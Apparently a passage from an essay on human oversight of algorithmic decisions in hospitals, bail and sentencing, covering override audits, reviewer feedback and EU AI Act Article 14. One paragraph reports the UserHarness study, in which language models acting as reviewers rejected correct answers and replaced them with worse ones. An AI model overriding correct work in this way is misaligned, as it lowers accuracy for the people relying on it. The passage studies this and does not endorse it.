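Even with costs included, these rules use averages from past cases, and defenders of expert review have several reasons to distrust such averages.

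A system's average accuracy is little guide to how it will perform on a kind of case it has never handled. Such cases can arise when a hospital starts treating children, buys a new scanner or installs an updated model. This is a reason to review every case of the new kind temporarily, with the expert recording her answer before she sees the system's. The review can end once the hospital has enough results. To be 95% confident that the system's error rate on these cases is below 2%, it needs about 150 cases in a row without an error. This doesn't justify letting the expert override the system whenever she chooses, because the new cases may be unfamiliar to her too, and most of her cases will be of familiar kinds, for which the system's record is still relevant.

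Rare failures may also be severe, or shared by every copy of the system. Physicians' mistakes are scattered, whereas every copy of a program can miss the same bleed in the same kind of patient. This is a strong reason to keep a veto, a way to switch the system off, and staff who can work without it. It is a weaker reason to rely on one alert reviewer. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year may also see a fault that affects one scan in 10,000 only once a year, and would have little reason to suspect a pattern. If 500 such radiologists report the fault to a shared log, the log would receive more than one case a day. Gaube and colleagues describe how such reports could lead a hospital committee to restrict the system to certain patients or suspend it.

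Some decisions depend on values as well as predictions. A judge can agree that a defendant has a 30% risk of a new arrest and still release him, because she thinks that risk does not justify jail. Since she accepts the prediction, its accuracy is no argument against her decision. This justifies discretion only over the question of value. She should record that she accepts the prediction and say what outweighs it, so that others can contest her reason. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from algorithmic advice on sentencing. Many people would defend leniency towards the young, but few would defend longer sentences for Black defendants, which the review treats as a possible sign of bias. If judges don't have to give reasons, it is hard to tell these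 two kinds of departure apart.

Showing people a prediction can also distort the value judgment. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. He recommends that the algorithm mostly decide when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and says too much human involvement could make the results worse in those cases. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use an algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

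Finally, someone must be accountable, which supports recorded reasons and a route of appeal. But people can answer for following the system as well as for overriding it, so accountability doesn't require unlimited discretion to override. It also doesn't have to fall on the person using the system. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he has also said that the system is wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors, who chose to use the system, were more responsible than the officers. Adding overseers can weaken accountability. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

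### How to audit overrides

The override log should contain the reviewer's first judgment, the system's answer and version, the reason for the override, the final answer and the outcome. Comparing each override with the answer it replaced shows whether it corrected an error or introduced one. If 60 of 100 overrides on yes-or-no questions were right, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so its lower end is barely above the break-even rate of 50%. If 50 reviewers at a hospital each made 100 overrides at random, one or two of them would be expected to get at least 60 right. If the true rate is 55%, the hospital needs about 380 overrides before the interval excludes 50%.

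A hospital can't tell from the overrides alone how many errors a reviewer let through. Suppose a system is 95% accurate, and the reviewer has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 cases she makes 250 corrective and 475 harmful overrides. Those counts are enough to show that her review lowers accuracy, but not that she accepted another 250 errors. To estimate that number, the hospital has to check a random sample of the 9,275 answers she left alone. A sample of 400 would contain about 11 errors, which puts the total she accepted between roughly 140 and 450 and her hit rate between about 35% and 65%. The checkers should see accepted and overridden cases mixed together, without knowing which are which or who gave which answer.

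Reviewers may override less often simply because a longer queue forces them to decide faster, so a change in the override rate is not evidence of better or worse judgment. *Discretion in the Loop*, a study of college advising, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

A hospital can also test its reviewers before giving them any power, by recording their overrides without acting on them. *UserHarness* (2026) did this with language models as the reviewers. Its system works out what people believe and want, and writes a proof for each answer. In one run, a model accepted or rejected each proof, but its verdicts had no effect. In an otherwise identical run, the model's own choice replaced each answer it rejected. With every model tested, the rejected answers were right more often than the replacements, which the models' objections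 alone would not have shown.

Auditing is harder when the decision can prevent the outcome from being observed, as in bail cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that an institution can still measure the effect of the algorithm's advice if it randomly chooses which cases come with that advice.

Suppose a judge sees the advice for one group of 100 defendants but not for another 100, and defendants are assigned to the groups at random. The number who would behave well if released, *N*, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

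| | Released and behaved well | Released and misbehaved | Held, but would have behaved well | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 60 | 15 | *N* − 60 | *N* − 45 |
| With advice | 60 | 13 | *N* − 60 | *N* − 47 |

Nobody can calculate the total errors in either group, but *N* cancels when one total is subtracted from the other, so the advice prevented two errors. The method requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if she told them their scores and that changed their behavior.

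Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a tool in Dane County, Wisconsin, that scores defendants on their age and criminal history to help judges choose between cash bail and release on a signature. Seeing the tool's recommendation reduced disagreement with it from 30% of cases to 24.5%, but did not change the overall error rate. Because nobody followed the tool automatically, the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done alone. Even so, the range showed that the tool would have made significantly more errors than the judge about missed hearings and new violent crime.

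This seems to contradict the finding by Angelova and colleagues that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm. The difference may come partly from the scoring, since Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed it in 25%. The researchers counted the tool's greater severity as an error whenever the defendant would have behaved well. An auditor therefore has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error before concluding that either the judge or the tool is better.

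### Whether reviewers learn from feedback

An institution that logs outcomes can also show them to its reviewers. Most experiments on human–AI decisions leave out this feedback, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants saw the right answer as they went along in only 10 of those studies. The typical study had one session and no practice, and the median number of cases was 30.

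The figures below give the difference between the pair and the better party alone, as Hedges' g. A positive value means complementarity.

| Studies | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

In studies that gave participants explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When participants had both, the estimate favored the combination, but its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 of the 370 results. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Perhaps people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which answers were wrong.

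The comparison can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because no study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Studies with feedback may have used easier tasks or better interfaces. In three datasets with results for each case, participants learned to follow a better AI when they had informative signals. This could make them as accurate as the AI without making them more accurate than it.

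People also need prompt and accurate feedback to learn. A radiologist who gets the result of a follow-up scan the next day can improve. A bail judge hears which of the people she released misbehaved, but never which of the people she jailed would have behaved well, so with experience she may become stricter without getting better at predicting who will misbehave.

### What European law requires, and Green's objection

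Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions
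- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending regulation, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

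Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers the power to override a system but includes no test of whether their overrides are right. It also warns them about accepting too much of the system's output but not about rejecting too much, so it could lower accuracy if it only makes them readier to override. However, its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a veto can do that while lowering accuracy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce and falls mainly on providers, although working conditions at the institution using the system also cause the bias.

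The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each confirm 20% of false matches and reject 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, together they confirm only 4% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. Accepting those extra rejections is sensible when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, national or EU law can waive the requirement for police, border control and asylum.

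Green's objection goes beyond accuracy. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed tools look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that using it to change sentences raises the same worries about error and due process that the court claimed to have answered.

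Some guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which puts pressure on reviewers to disagree. If the system is more accurate than they are, extra overrides made to show independence would introduce more errors than they corrected.

Green's remedy for a flawed algorithm is to improve it or stop using it. That works for known flaws, but not for undiscovered ones such as the software fault in Allegheny County, where hotline staff did protect some children. Green mentions that case and accepts that better training and design could improve oversight somewhat. He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to test how people use it, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and publish evidence that their oversight works. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject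 the plan. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking overrides, including whether they treat racial groups differently.
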